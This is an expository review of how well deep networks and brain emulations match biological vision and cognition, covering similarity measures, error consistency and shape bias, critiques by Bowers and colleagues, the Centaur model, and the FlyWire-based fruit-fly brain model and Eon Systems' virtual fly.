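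The fusiform face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, but the networks' face units did not. A place area responds less to a scene when there are people in it, and the networks' place units did not show this drop. So a network's units can pass the usual test for "face units" and still differ from the brain's face area in how strongly they respond to some faces.

The results from Brain-Score and from Zhang and colleagues give little reason to expect these gaps to close as networks improve. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) offers an explanation. Engineers improve networks by making them bigger and giving them more data. The brain got its abilities through evolution and childhood development, under constraints that the networks never faced, and each step depended on what was already there. Larger networks may therefore predict brain activity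 better without getting any closer to the way the brain came to do things.

### From a shared representation to a shared mechanism

Researchers often cite representational similarity analysis as evidence that networks and the visual cortex use the same mechanism. The philosopher Bojana Grujičić objects to this inference in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. There are several ways to measure how far apart two patterns of activity are, and she argues that each measure picks out a different kind of mechanism.

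A network could match a brain area closely by one measure of distance and badly by another. Suppose three neurons respond to a spaniel with (1, 2, 3), to a terrier with (2, 4, 6) and to a teapot with (3, 2, 1). A measure based on correlation ignores the overall strength of a pattern, so the distance between the two dogs is 0, and the spaniel and the teapot are as far apart as possible. Straight-line distance takes strength into account, and by that measure the spaniel is 3.7 from the terrier but only 2.8 from the teapot.

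The better measure depends on how the brain uses the signal. Correlation is appropriate if later areas respond to the relative activity of these neurons, and straight-line distance is appropriate if they respond to its absolute level. According to Grujičić, nothing at present settles which of the two matters for recognising objects, so a match in similarity analysis doesn't establish how the brain recognises them. She also denies that the networks show even how the brain might do it, because researchers build them with so little theory, and simplify them so much, that we can learn too little about the visual cortex from their solutions.

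Cao and Yamins, who count such networks as explanations, could answer that all explanations simplify. Grujičić agrees that they do. For example, biologists explain how cells make proteins with the formula "DNA to RNA to protein", which leaves out nearly every detail but still identifies the main stages and their order. The two sides disagree about whether a network's main stages correspond to those of the visual cortex. More data of the same kind won't resolve this, because every similarity score depends on a choice of measure.

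Interventions are better than prediction scores at showing why a model predicts brain activity. Toneva's team disrupted a network's information about word length to show what their encoding model relied on, which the score alone could not have shown. Dipani and Ratan Murty removed units from networks and found that the category units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's category areas, so the units that look most like the face area may not be the ones the prediction depends on. Both experiments intervened only on networks, and it is usually far from clear which neurons researchers would have to silence to do the equivalent in a brain.

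Toneva suggests instead using the networks as biologists use mice and fruit flies. Nobody designed the mouse to test a theory of the brain, and biologists have to discover how it works before drawing conclusions about people. She thinks the same is true of trained networks, and that researchers can also adjust them, for example by training them further on brain recordings. Grujičić mentions this view as an alternative to the one she attacks. Under this view, a network has to meet a much lower standard, because a fruit fly can be informative without closely resembling a human. Researchers also can't assume that what holds for the network holds for the brain.

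### Whether prediction explains anything

Serre and Pavlick argue that even if a network predicted the activity of every neuron in someone's brain, it wouldn't explain how the brain works. Their example is the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who accurately predicted the motion of the planets using a false theory that they moved on circles whose centres moved on other circles.

They also describe a modern version of the problem. Researchers trained networks on artificial orbits that obeyed Newton's laws, and the networks learned to predict the orbits very accurately. But the networks failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that they hadn't learned the laws. If a network can miss simple, known laws that all its training data obeyed, one trained on noisy and incomplete brain recordings may not find the brain's algorithm. Serre and Pavlick apply the point to the mouse model of Wang and colleagues.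 They accept that its weights partly agree with the anatomy of the cortex, but say this doesn't show how the circuits compute.

In traditional neuroscience, the same model could more often both predict and explain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose equations for a neuron's spike have just four variables. The equations predict the shape of the voltage pulse and explain it by sodium flowing quickly into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely accurately but gives people no comparable explanation to reason with.

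Part of the difficulty is that these models are so large. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that a person can use Newton's laws to explain to a child why pulling in his arms makes him spin faster on a chair. It isn't clear that anyone could reduce a model with millions of weights to something as easy to think with. Serre and Pavlick worry that neuroscientists will exchange one black box for another of similar complexity.

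People who build these models usually claim something more modest. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Takuya Ito, a scientist at IBM Research, compares large AI models to a new imaging technology, which helps researchers investigate the brain but isn't a theory of it. Jean-Rémi King, one of the researchers behind TRIBE v2, argues that separate, tightly controlled experiments have produced precise findings that don't always connect, and he hopes that one model trained across many conditions will bring them together. He and his colleagues also say that the model's predictions still need experimental tests. Ptolemy's example doesn't undermine these claims. Astronomers could use his tables to decide where to point an instrument, and a digital twin can likewise help researchers decide which animal experiments are worth running.

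A better reply to the charge about black boxes is that a network is much easier to open than a brain, because researchers can record and alter every unit. Serre and Pavlick base their own hope for the field on this. They point to evidence that language models represent grammatical categories and that these representations affect what the models write. Researchers have also found that after a language model reads "good", adding one pattern of activity makes it produce "bad" and adding another makes it produce "bueno". The same patterns work for many other words, so the model seems to encode a relation such as "opposite of" as a consistent direction in its activity.

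If human brains encode relations in the same way, the difference between the brain's responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference between its responses to "hot" and "cold". Neuroscientists could test this prediction with scans or electrodes, and either result would be informative. The idea came from studying how a network works, and could not have come from the network's prediction score. Serre and Pavlick think such work is worthwhile even if the network's mechanism turns out to differ from the brain's.

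The Transmitter reports that Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault's debate over whether neuroscientists need to model the body is also a debate over whether AI models that predict brain activity will help explain how the brain works. Almost all the recordings behind today's models come from people or animals that kept still while they watched, listened or read. Under those conditions a model can leave out the body and lose very little accuracy, as Wang and colleagues found when they removed the mouse's running speed and eye position from theirs. But when an animal moves, its own actions determine much of what it sees next. When a cat turns its head, the whole image on its retina changes, and its brain has to distinguish that change from a mouse running past. A model fitted to animals that can't turn their heads has no data on how the brain does this, and its prediction score wouldn't reveal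 the gap.

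## Whether networks that match people's choices also err and reason like people

Brain recordings are expensive and hard to interpret, so many researchers instead give networks and people the same task and compare their answers. Networks classify ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that both were about 96% accurate at sorting photographs into 16 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and chairs.

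Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two systems work alike. Suppose two students each answer 80 of 100 exam questions correctly. They may have missed the same 20 questions or 20 different ones. Even if they missed the same 20, one student might have reasoned through the exam and failed the hardest questions, while the other memorised a textbook that didn't cover them.

A researcher can show that two systems are equally accurate by comparing their total scores. Showing that they make the same errors requires both systems' answers to every item, on a test hard enough that both often fail. Even identical answers do not show that the systems use the same process, since an abacus and a calculator reach the same sums in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy.

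### Counting shared errors

Two accurate observers will agree on most images even if they work in completely different ways. Say each of them labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They should both be right on 64 images (0.8 × 0.8) and both be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68 by chance, where "agree" means that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency measures how far the real agreement exceeds this level. The usual formula is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

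κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 76 images, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. They both fail on 8 images, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, when two observers are equally accurate, as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their agreement. In the example, the second observer would copy the first on a quarter of the images and respond independently on the rest.

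Kappa doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, the formula counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Kappa also depends on accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 70% of images and a network on 95%. Even if every one of the network's errors is also a human error, the two agree on only 75% of images, and chance alone would give 68%. Their kappa can't exceed about 0.22, however alike they are in other ways, and it would be 0 if the network made no mistakes.

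Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that with 400 images the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 comparison. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, chosen so that accuracy is around 75%. When they added confidence intervals to the 2021 comparison, people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. But each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

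### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between how people and networks recognise objects is in their use of shape and texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and others used a program to copy the texture of one photograph onto the contents of another, making images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly identified the objects by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet leaned towards texture.

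Researchers summarise this with a shape bias, the share of shape and texture answers that follow the shape. A network that gives the shape answer for 60 images, the texture answer for 20 and some other answer for 20 has a shape bias of 60/80 = 75%. Because the measure ignores other answers, a network that gives 6 shape answers, no texture answers and 94 wrong ones has a shape bias of 100%. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, put the human shape bias at 96%.

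Geirhos and colleagues then compared errors on 1,280 of these images. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, had 0.080. The most surprising result was for CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops whose designers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream" because of its Brain-Score results. Its kappa with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. So a network can rank first on a benchmark based largely on predicting neural activity and still make much the same mistakes as a standard network. Networks' errors were also more consistent with one another than people's were, which fits the worry that networks converge because they share a training method and training data.

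These figures are out of date. They describe convolutional networks trained on about a million labelled photographs, and later networks are larger, learn from far more images and often also learn from captions.

### Where shared errors stand now

Wolff and colleagues report results for three networks on model-vs-human, a benchmark with 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or inverted colours. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The networks are a vision transformer with 22 billion weights; OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; and Imagen, an image generator that researchers turned into a classifier.

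| Observer | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Some of these networks have almost no texture bias left, and Imagen favours shape slightly more than people do. But Imagen's errors still matched people's less closely than people's errors matched each other's, with a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.43 between people.

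Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's good results than some researchers' suggestion that learning to generate images makes a network see more as people do. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, which doesn't generate anything, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining. The human eye also blurs what it sees, and early visual processing removes more fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. So part of the apparent difference in strategy arose because the networks had been working from sharper pictures than the people had.

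The researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on the benchmark, which tends to inflate a result. A filter built from earlier measurements of human sensitivity to detail gave almost the same kappa, 0.365, which makes the finding much more convincing. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's, so some of the gain in kappa probably comes from this closer match.

On a newer set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for different families of networks and concluded that the behavioural differences were still quite large.

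Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 80 black silhouettes from the 2019 texture study. Ten people had already named the objects, with an average accuracy of 72%. Thirty-four models beat the people's average accuracy, and four of these also reached the average kappa between two people, 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa. The other 30 were all below the human average kappa, and the typical one reached about 78% of it. Models with almost the same accuracy sometimes had very different kappas.

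So networks no longer always make different errors from people. On silhouettes, at least, a few systems are as consistent with a group of people as people are with each other. But the test is small, and agreement between people varied widely, with the kappa for two people ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. The images and human answers had also been public for years, so the commercial models may have been trained on some of them.

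Two systems can also have a high kappa on silhouettes without sharing a process. Some silhouettes are hard for any observer because the outline contains too little information. A dog seen from the front may look like a bear, and a bottle may look like a knife. Two systems that work differently would both tend to fail on these images and succeed on easy ones, such as a bicycle seen from the side. Kappa corrects for overall accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between images.

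Athreya and Malladi also found that the silhouette results didn't carry over to other tasks. They tested models on picking the colour least like the others from a set of three, picking the odd one out of three objects, and counting the groups of coloured dots in a chart. The correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Earlier studies suggest that people can handle somewhere between 6 and 12 colours in the dot-counting task, but accuracy didn't follow that limit in any family of models. This last result rests on only 40 charts, with no individual human answers for comparison.

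### What benchmarks leave out

Error consistency is stricter than accuracy, but it is still a score on a collection of images. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object to relying on such scores at all. People who call deep networks the best models of human vision usually point out that they classify photographs more accurately than any other model and best predict people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues reply that a network that shares little with human vision could do all three, because none of these results shows which features the predictions depend on. They add that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology.

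Suppose a network tells bananas from cucumbers by colour, while people use shape. The two will agree on nearly every ordinary photograph, because bananas are usually yellow and cucumbers green, so testing them on more ordinary photographs won't reveal the difference. An experimenter can reveal it by showing people and the network a green banana. This is what Bowers and colleagues mean by a controlled experiment, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis about what matters, changes that one thing, and checks whether people and the network respond in the same way.

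Some networks do learn such shortcuts. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers marked most of the training pictures in each category with a single pixel that indicated the category, and the networks learned to classify by that pixel. In 2022, Baker and Elder disrupted the arrangement of objects' parts and found that people depended strongly on the arrangement, but four networks, including ResNet-50, CORnet and a transformer, did not show the human pattern.

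*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with 29 commentaries and a response by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, which quotes many of the commentaries. Several commentators read the article as a call for psychologists to give up on deep networks. Felix Wichmann and others wrote that it offered no evidence that future designs and training methods couldn't overcome the networks' failures. They also argued that science needs both prediction and explanation, because "a prediction without explanation does not aid understanding" and an explanation that predicts nothing shouldn't be trusted.

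Bowers and colleagues answer that they never asked anyone to abandon deep networks. The first of the four research approaches they recommend is to keep working with these networks, changing their design and training until they explain the experiments. So much of this dispute is about how to judge networks and how much to claim for them now.

Bradley Love and Robert Mok disagree more deeply. They think decades of laboratory studies have produced "cognitive science trivia", with a small model for each finding and no account of how people see in the real world. In their view, a serious model of vision has to work on photographs, and researchers should ask which of the available models is most probable given the data, since there is little point in proving a model false if everyone knows it is incomplete.

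This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the result depends on which data count. Deep networks do best on photographs and brain scans, but a model that can't process photographs may do better on the findings of perceptual psychology. Bowers and colleagues give the example of JIM, a network from the 1990s that recognises simple line drawings and reproduces people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. JIM would get no score on a benchmark of photographs. That is a poor reason to ignore it if the goal is to understand human vision, though it can't help predict what a person will see in a particular photograph.

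Love and Mok also pointed to an experiment from Love's laboratory that tests more than correlation. The researchers replaced the activity in one layer of a network with activity derived from the brain of a person looking at the same picture, then let the network's remaining layers name the object. The network still named objects more often than chance, which they took as evidence that the two representations are alike. But Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They add that even a successful replacement could work for the wrong reasons, if information about shape in the brain happened to substitute for information about texture in the network. Noise in the recordings could account for some of the loss, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that the representations differ, but it gives only weak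 support to the claim that they are the same.

Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham think networks do explain one finding from psychology, that people are much worse at recognising faces upside down and that the loss is larger for faces than for other objects. Networks show the same pattern. Bowers and colleagues reply that a network trained to identify equal numbers of human faces and of individual birds of one species has about as much trouble with upside-down birds as with upside-down faces. In the network, the effect comes from expertise. Most studies of people, however, find a larger effect for faces even among experts on another category. Yovel and her colleagues suggest that bird-watchers may still be more expert at faces than at birds. Researchers could test that idea, and if it is right, the network will have explained something about people.

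In other cases, networks do err like people. Bowers and colleagues accept that networks trained without labels make some of the same mistakes as people about how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels do not. That result came from a controlled experiment and may help explain how people learn to see.

The critics have the stronger argument about evidence. None of the replies that the response quotes explains how a benchmark of ordinary photographs could distinguish a network that uses colour from a person who uses shape. The critics' claim that networks explain almost nothing in psychology is harder to judge, because it depends on which findings one counts and which networks one tests. Most of these experiments also used networks that are now several years old. The shape bias of vision systems has changed so much since 2019 that researchers would need to repeat the other experiments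 on current systems before treating the failures as permanent.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

A controlled experiment usually starts with a guess about what matters, such as colour or the arrangement of parts. Researchers can also use the network to generate test images by looking for metamers, which are inputs that differ physically but look the same to an observer. People have metamers too. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and to most people the mixture looks the same as pure yellow light, because both lights excite each of the eye's three types of colour receptor by the same amount.

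A layer of a network also discards information. Suppose a layer had only one unit, which added up the brightness of two pixels. Pixels of 3 and 1 would give the same activity as pixels of 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. Everything after that layer would treat the three images as identical. In a real layer with thousands of units, researchers have to search for such images:

1. They show the network a photograph, such as one of a dog, and record the activity of the chosen layer.
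2. They start again from an image of random noise and record the layer's activity for that.
3. They adjust the pixels by the method that researchers use to design images that excite a neuron, but here the aim is to reduce the difference between the two patterns of activity.
4. They repeat this until the patterns are almost the same, then check that the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph.

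The result is a metamer of the dog photograph for that layer. The researchers show it to people without telling them what it is. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should see a dog. If they see meaningless noise, the network must be missing differences that are obvious to them. A network could match people's answers on every photograph in a benchmark and still fail this test, because benchmarks of ordinary photographs don't include such images.

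*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather and others, 2019), which Bowers and colleagues cite, reports this kind of test. Failing it is strong evidence against a shared representation at that layer, because the test is a direct comparison that needs no fitted weights. Passing is weaker evidence for a shared representation, because the network could still respond to details that people overlook, as it does with adversarial examples.

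### Centaur, a model of human choices

Most of the evidence on shared errors concerns vision. Centaur is a more ambitious attempt to predict people's choices across many kinds of psychology experiment, including those on inductive reasoning, abstract reasoning and decisions under uncertainty. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. They built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on Psych-101, a collection of results from psychology experiments.

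Psychologists normally write a separate model for each task, with a few adjustable numbers that have a psychological meaning, such as how quickly a person learns from a surprising reward. If the model fits, those numbers help explain the person's behavior. Centaur has billions of weights with no such meaning, but it covers all the tasks with one model.

The two-step task is a good example of what Centaur can do. In a common version, a player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the green one, but sometimes they go to the other planet. On each planet the player may find treasure, and the chances change slowly. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on the green planet by a rare accident, and finds treasure. Psychologists call players model-free if they repeat what worked and take ship A again. They call players model-based if they use a mental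 model of where the ships go, and so switch to ship B because it usually flies to the green planet.

People fall into clusters on this task, some mostly model-free and others mostly model-based. If half of all players scored 0.1 on a scale from model-free to model-based and the other half scored 0.9, a program that copied the average would score 0.5 and play like neither group. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which assesses Centaur as a theory of cognition, reports that Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the task by itself and found that it reproduced both clusters in about the right proportions. It therefore reproduced people's less effective strategies as well as their better ones, not just their average score.

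Its predictions of people's responses are good but far from certain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.51, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% (*e*^(−0.51) = 0.60). Guessing between two options would give 50%, or a value of 0.69.

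The same paper points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the calculation that defines the model-based strategy, in which a player values each ship by where it is likely to go. Centaur might have learned something equivalent in training, as language models sometimes do. Or it might have learned what sequences of choices tend to look like, and continue them without working out the value of either ship. Either would produce the two clusters. To find out which it learned, researchers would have to change Centaur's internal activity, for example its representation of ship B's usual destination, and check whether its choice changes accordingly.

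Critics see this as a problem with the whole approach. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a paper on the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science, cites one such critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Their complaint resembles the one Bowers and colleagues make about vision. Even if Centaur predicted choices better than every specialised model, psychologists would still need to know why people choose as they do.

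Changing a task's instructions is a simpler controlled experiment than examining the model's internals. If the instructions told players to avoid treasure, people would change their behaviour at once, so if Centaur went on predicting the usual choices, it could not have been using the instructions as people do. Removing the instructions tests how much of the prediction comes from the record of earlier choices. If players repeat their previous choice 75% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 75% of the time without knowing what the task is. A model that predicts just as well without the instructions may be relying on such patterns.

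Centaur could still be useful for predicting behavior in experiments with the usual instructions despite such a failure. But the failure would undermine any claim that Centaur understands a task as a participant does, and would be a reason to distrust its predictions for a new task that differs mainly in its instructions.

### Using a model as a stand-in for people

A model that predicts people's choices could save a lot of time and money. A psychologist could try out a hundred versions of an experiment before recruiting anyone, and a designer could use a vision model to predict whether readers will understand a chart. Athreya and Malladi say that vision models already caption charts and screen designs on people's behalf, but they warn against using them as drop-in replacements for human viewers, because a model that matches people on one task can differ sharply from them on another.

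High accuracy makes a model worse for some of these purposes. If readers misread 28 of 100 charts and a model misreads 5, a designer who uses the model's errors to find confusing charts would miss at least 23 of the 28. A less accurate model with human-like errors would be more useful. Designers may also be able to limit an accurate model to the visual information people get, as Wolff and colleagues did by blurring the images.

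A model is safest to use when researchers already have human data on the same task under the same conditions. They can then compare its errors with people's, check whether it agrees with a person as closely as two people agree with each other, and change a detail or two, such as the wording or colours, to see whether the model and the people respond alike. But people most want models to stand in for human subjects in situations nobody has tested, where there are no human answers to check against. There, a model is an easy way to generate hypotheses, and a researcher who finds something surprising in its answers should run the experiment on people before believing it.

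## Copying a brain neuron by neuron

A model fitted to people's choices or to brain recordings is least trustworthy in situations not covered by its data. Supporters of whole-brain emulation hope to avoid this problem by copying the brain's parts. If a simulation contained every neuron, with the same connections and the same responses to inputs as in the real brain, it should behave like the animal it was copied from even in new situations, and nobody would need to know what algorithm the brain uses.

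*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, Centaur and the digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex are both simulations.

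### From living tissue to a simulation

The first step is to record the brain activity of a living animal. The usual method for large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging, which Wang and colleagues used on mice and which relies on a glowing protein. It typically takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes, and the animal's head is usually clamped in place. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's nervous system.

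The second step destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome. The images show where the synapses are but contain little information about the molecules that determine each synapse's strength and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. They often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. They also capture a single moment, so they don't show how experience would change the synapses.

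Next, the researchers need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. They can measure this with a fine electrode, but only for one or a few cells at a time, so they measure some cells of each type and assume the rest behave the same way. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides are harder to account for because they can spread between neurons that share no synapse, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Most models also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, although nobody knows how much they matter.

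Finally, the researchers run the simulation and compare it with the living animal. The simulated brain needs something to sense and move, so this step also requires a simulated body and environment, or at least a substitute for the signals the brain would exchange with them.

### A simple model of a neuron

Most simulations of whole brains use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a cell to one voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, it leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires when it crosses a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

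d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*_rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons. *T* is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage leaks. τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how fast the input fades. Shortly after another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the synapses excite, or falls by the same amount if they inhibit. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, *v* returns to −52, and the neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

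For example, a neuron at −50 millivolts with no input changes by (0 − 2)/20 = −0.1 millivolts per millisecond, so it drifts back towards rest. If a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 synapses, its *g* jumps to 27.5 millivolts but decays before the voltage can rise that far. The voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later, only 4.3 millivolts above rest, and the neuron needs to reach 7 to fire. A second spike 5 milliseconds after the first would raise the peak to about 8.4 millivolts, which is enough. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire.

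The equations ignore the neuron's shape, and the model uses the same constants for every neuron. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and describe the channels with equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's.

### A fruit fly's brain from its wiring

The fly model needs a count of the synapses between every pair of neurons, which came from FlyWire, a project that mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and others combined existing electron microscope images with software that predicted where the synapses were and which neurotransmitter each neuron released. The map has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, correcting it took 33 person-years.

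Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 of these neurons. They used the predicted neurotransmitters to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit, and took every constant from earlier studies except the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They set that number using the feeding circuit, so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

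The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but one number can't determine which neurons should carry the signal. To test whether the wiring mattered, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9 in all the simulations with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring.

They then compared simulated interventions with real ones. In living flies, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had correctly predicted the result for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 87%. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that moved the proboscis and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type.

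Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the 106-type screen, the figure was 84%.

The model's most convincing successes were surprising predictions. Biologists had thought that a little-understood class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding when the sugar was weak but not when it was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, one group of touch neurons has 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers cleaning. The model predicted that this group would nonetheless fail to activate the neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The grooming results are especially useful because the model's only free parameter was tuned on feeding, so they test the model on a behavior it was not fitted to.

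A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it would do nothing. Phantom inhibits other neurons, and every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no activity for Phantom to reduce. In a real fly, Phantom may work by quieting a neuron that was suppressing the response. The model also failed on Usnea, a neuron type that helps start feeding. Disabling a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells had the same effect on flies' behavior as silencing Usnea, so Usnea may act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

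These matched interventions are better evidence of a shared mechanism than any prediction score, but they cover only brief responses to taste and touch. The model does not simulate hunger, learning or spontaneous activity.

### The embodied fly of 2026

Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* credited the behaviours to the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics". It also gave the original brain model's accuracy as 95%, but that figure is for the 106-type screen, and the overall result was 91%.

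The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, with the FlyWire wiring |
| Vision | An existing model of the fly's motion pathway, which has little effect on behaviour so far |
| Body | An existing physical model with 87 joints, made from an X-ray scan of a fly |
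| Walking | Controllers trained to imitate the walking of real flies |
| Link from brain to body | A few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, with effects on movement that the team chose by hand |

The simulated brain influences when the fly turns, cleans itself or eats, while trained controllers move its legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This approach is reasonable for studying the brain's commands, but Eon uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals out of a real fly's brain.

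The virtual fly also lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in males. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which presents a newer map of the brain and cord together, reports that the neurons controlling a body part are influenced most strongly by sensory neurons in the same part, forming local loops. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes this as a challenge to the idea that control is centralised. If so, some of the circuitry that shapes a fly's walk is in the cord, which Eon replaced with trained controllers.

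Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a simulation of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so a virtual fly's walking can't show that the brain driving it is a good copy of a fly's.

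The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, who works on such models at the Janelia Research Campus. He thinks that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that outsiders can't tell whether Eon's does better because the company hasn't published the details. The comparison isn't exact, because Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand, although the magazine says that Eon joined the parts with deep reinforcement learning. Either way, the obvious control is to shuffle the fly's wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did for the brain alone, then repeat the demonstration and see whether the fly still finds food, cleans itself and eats at the right times. Shiu told the magazine that it was fair to say Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

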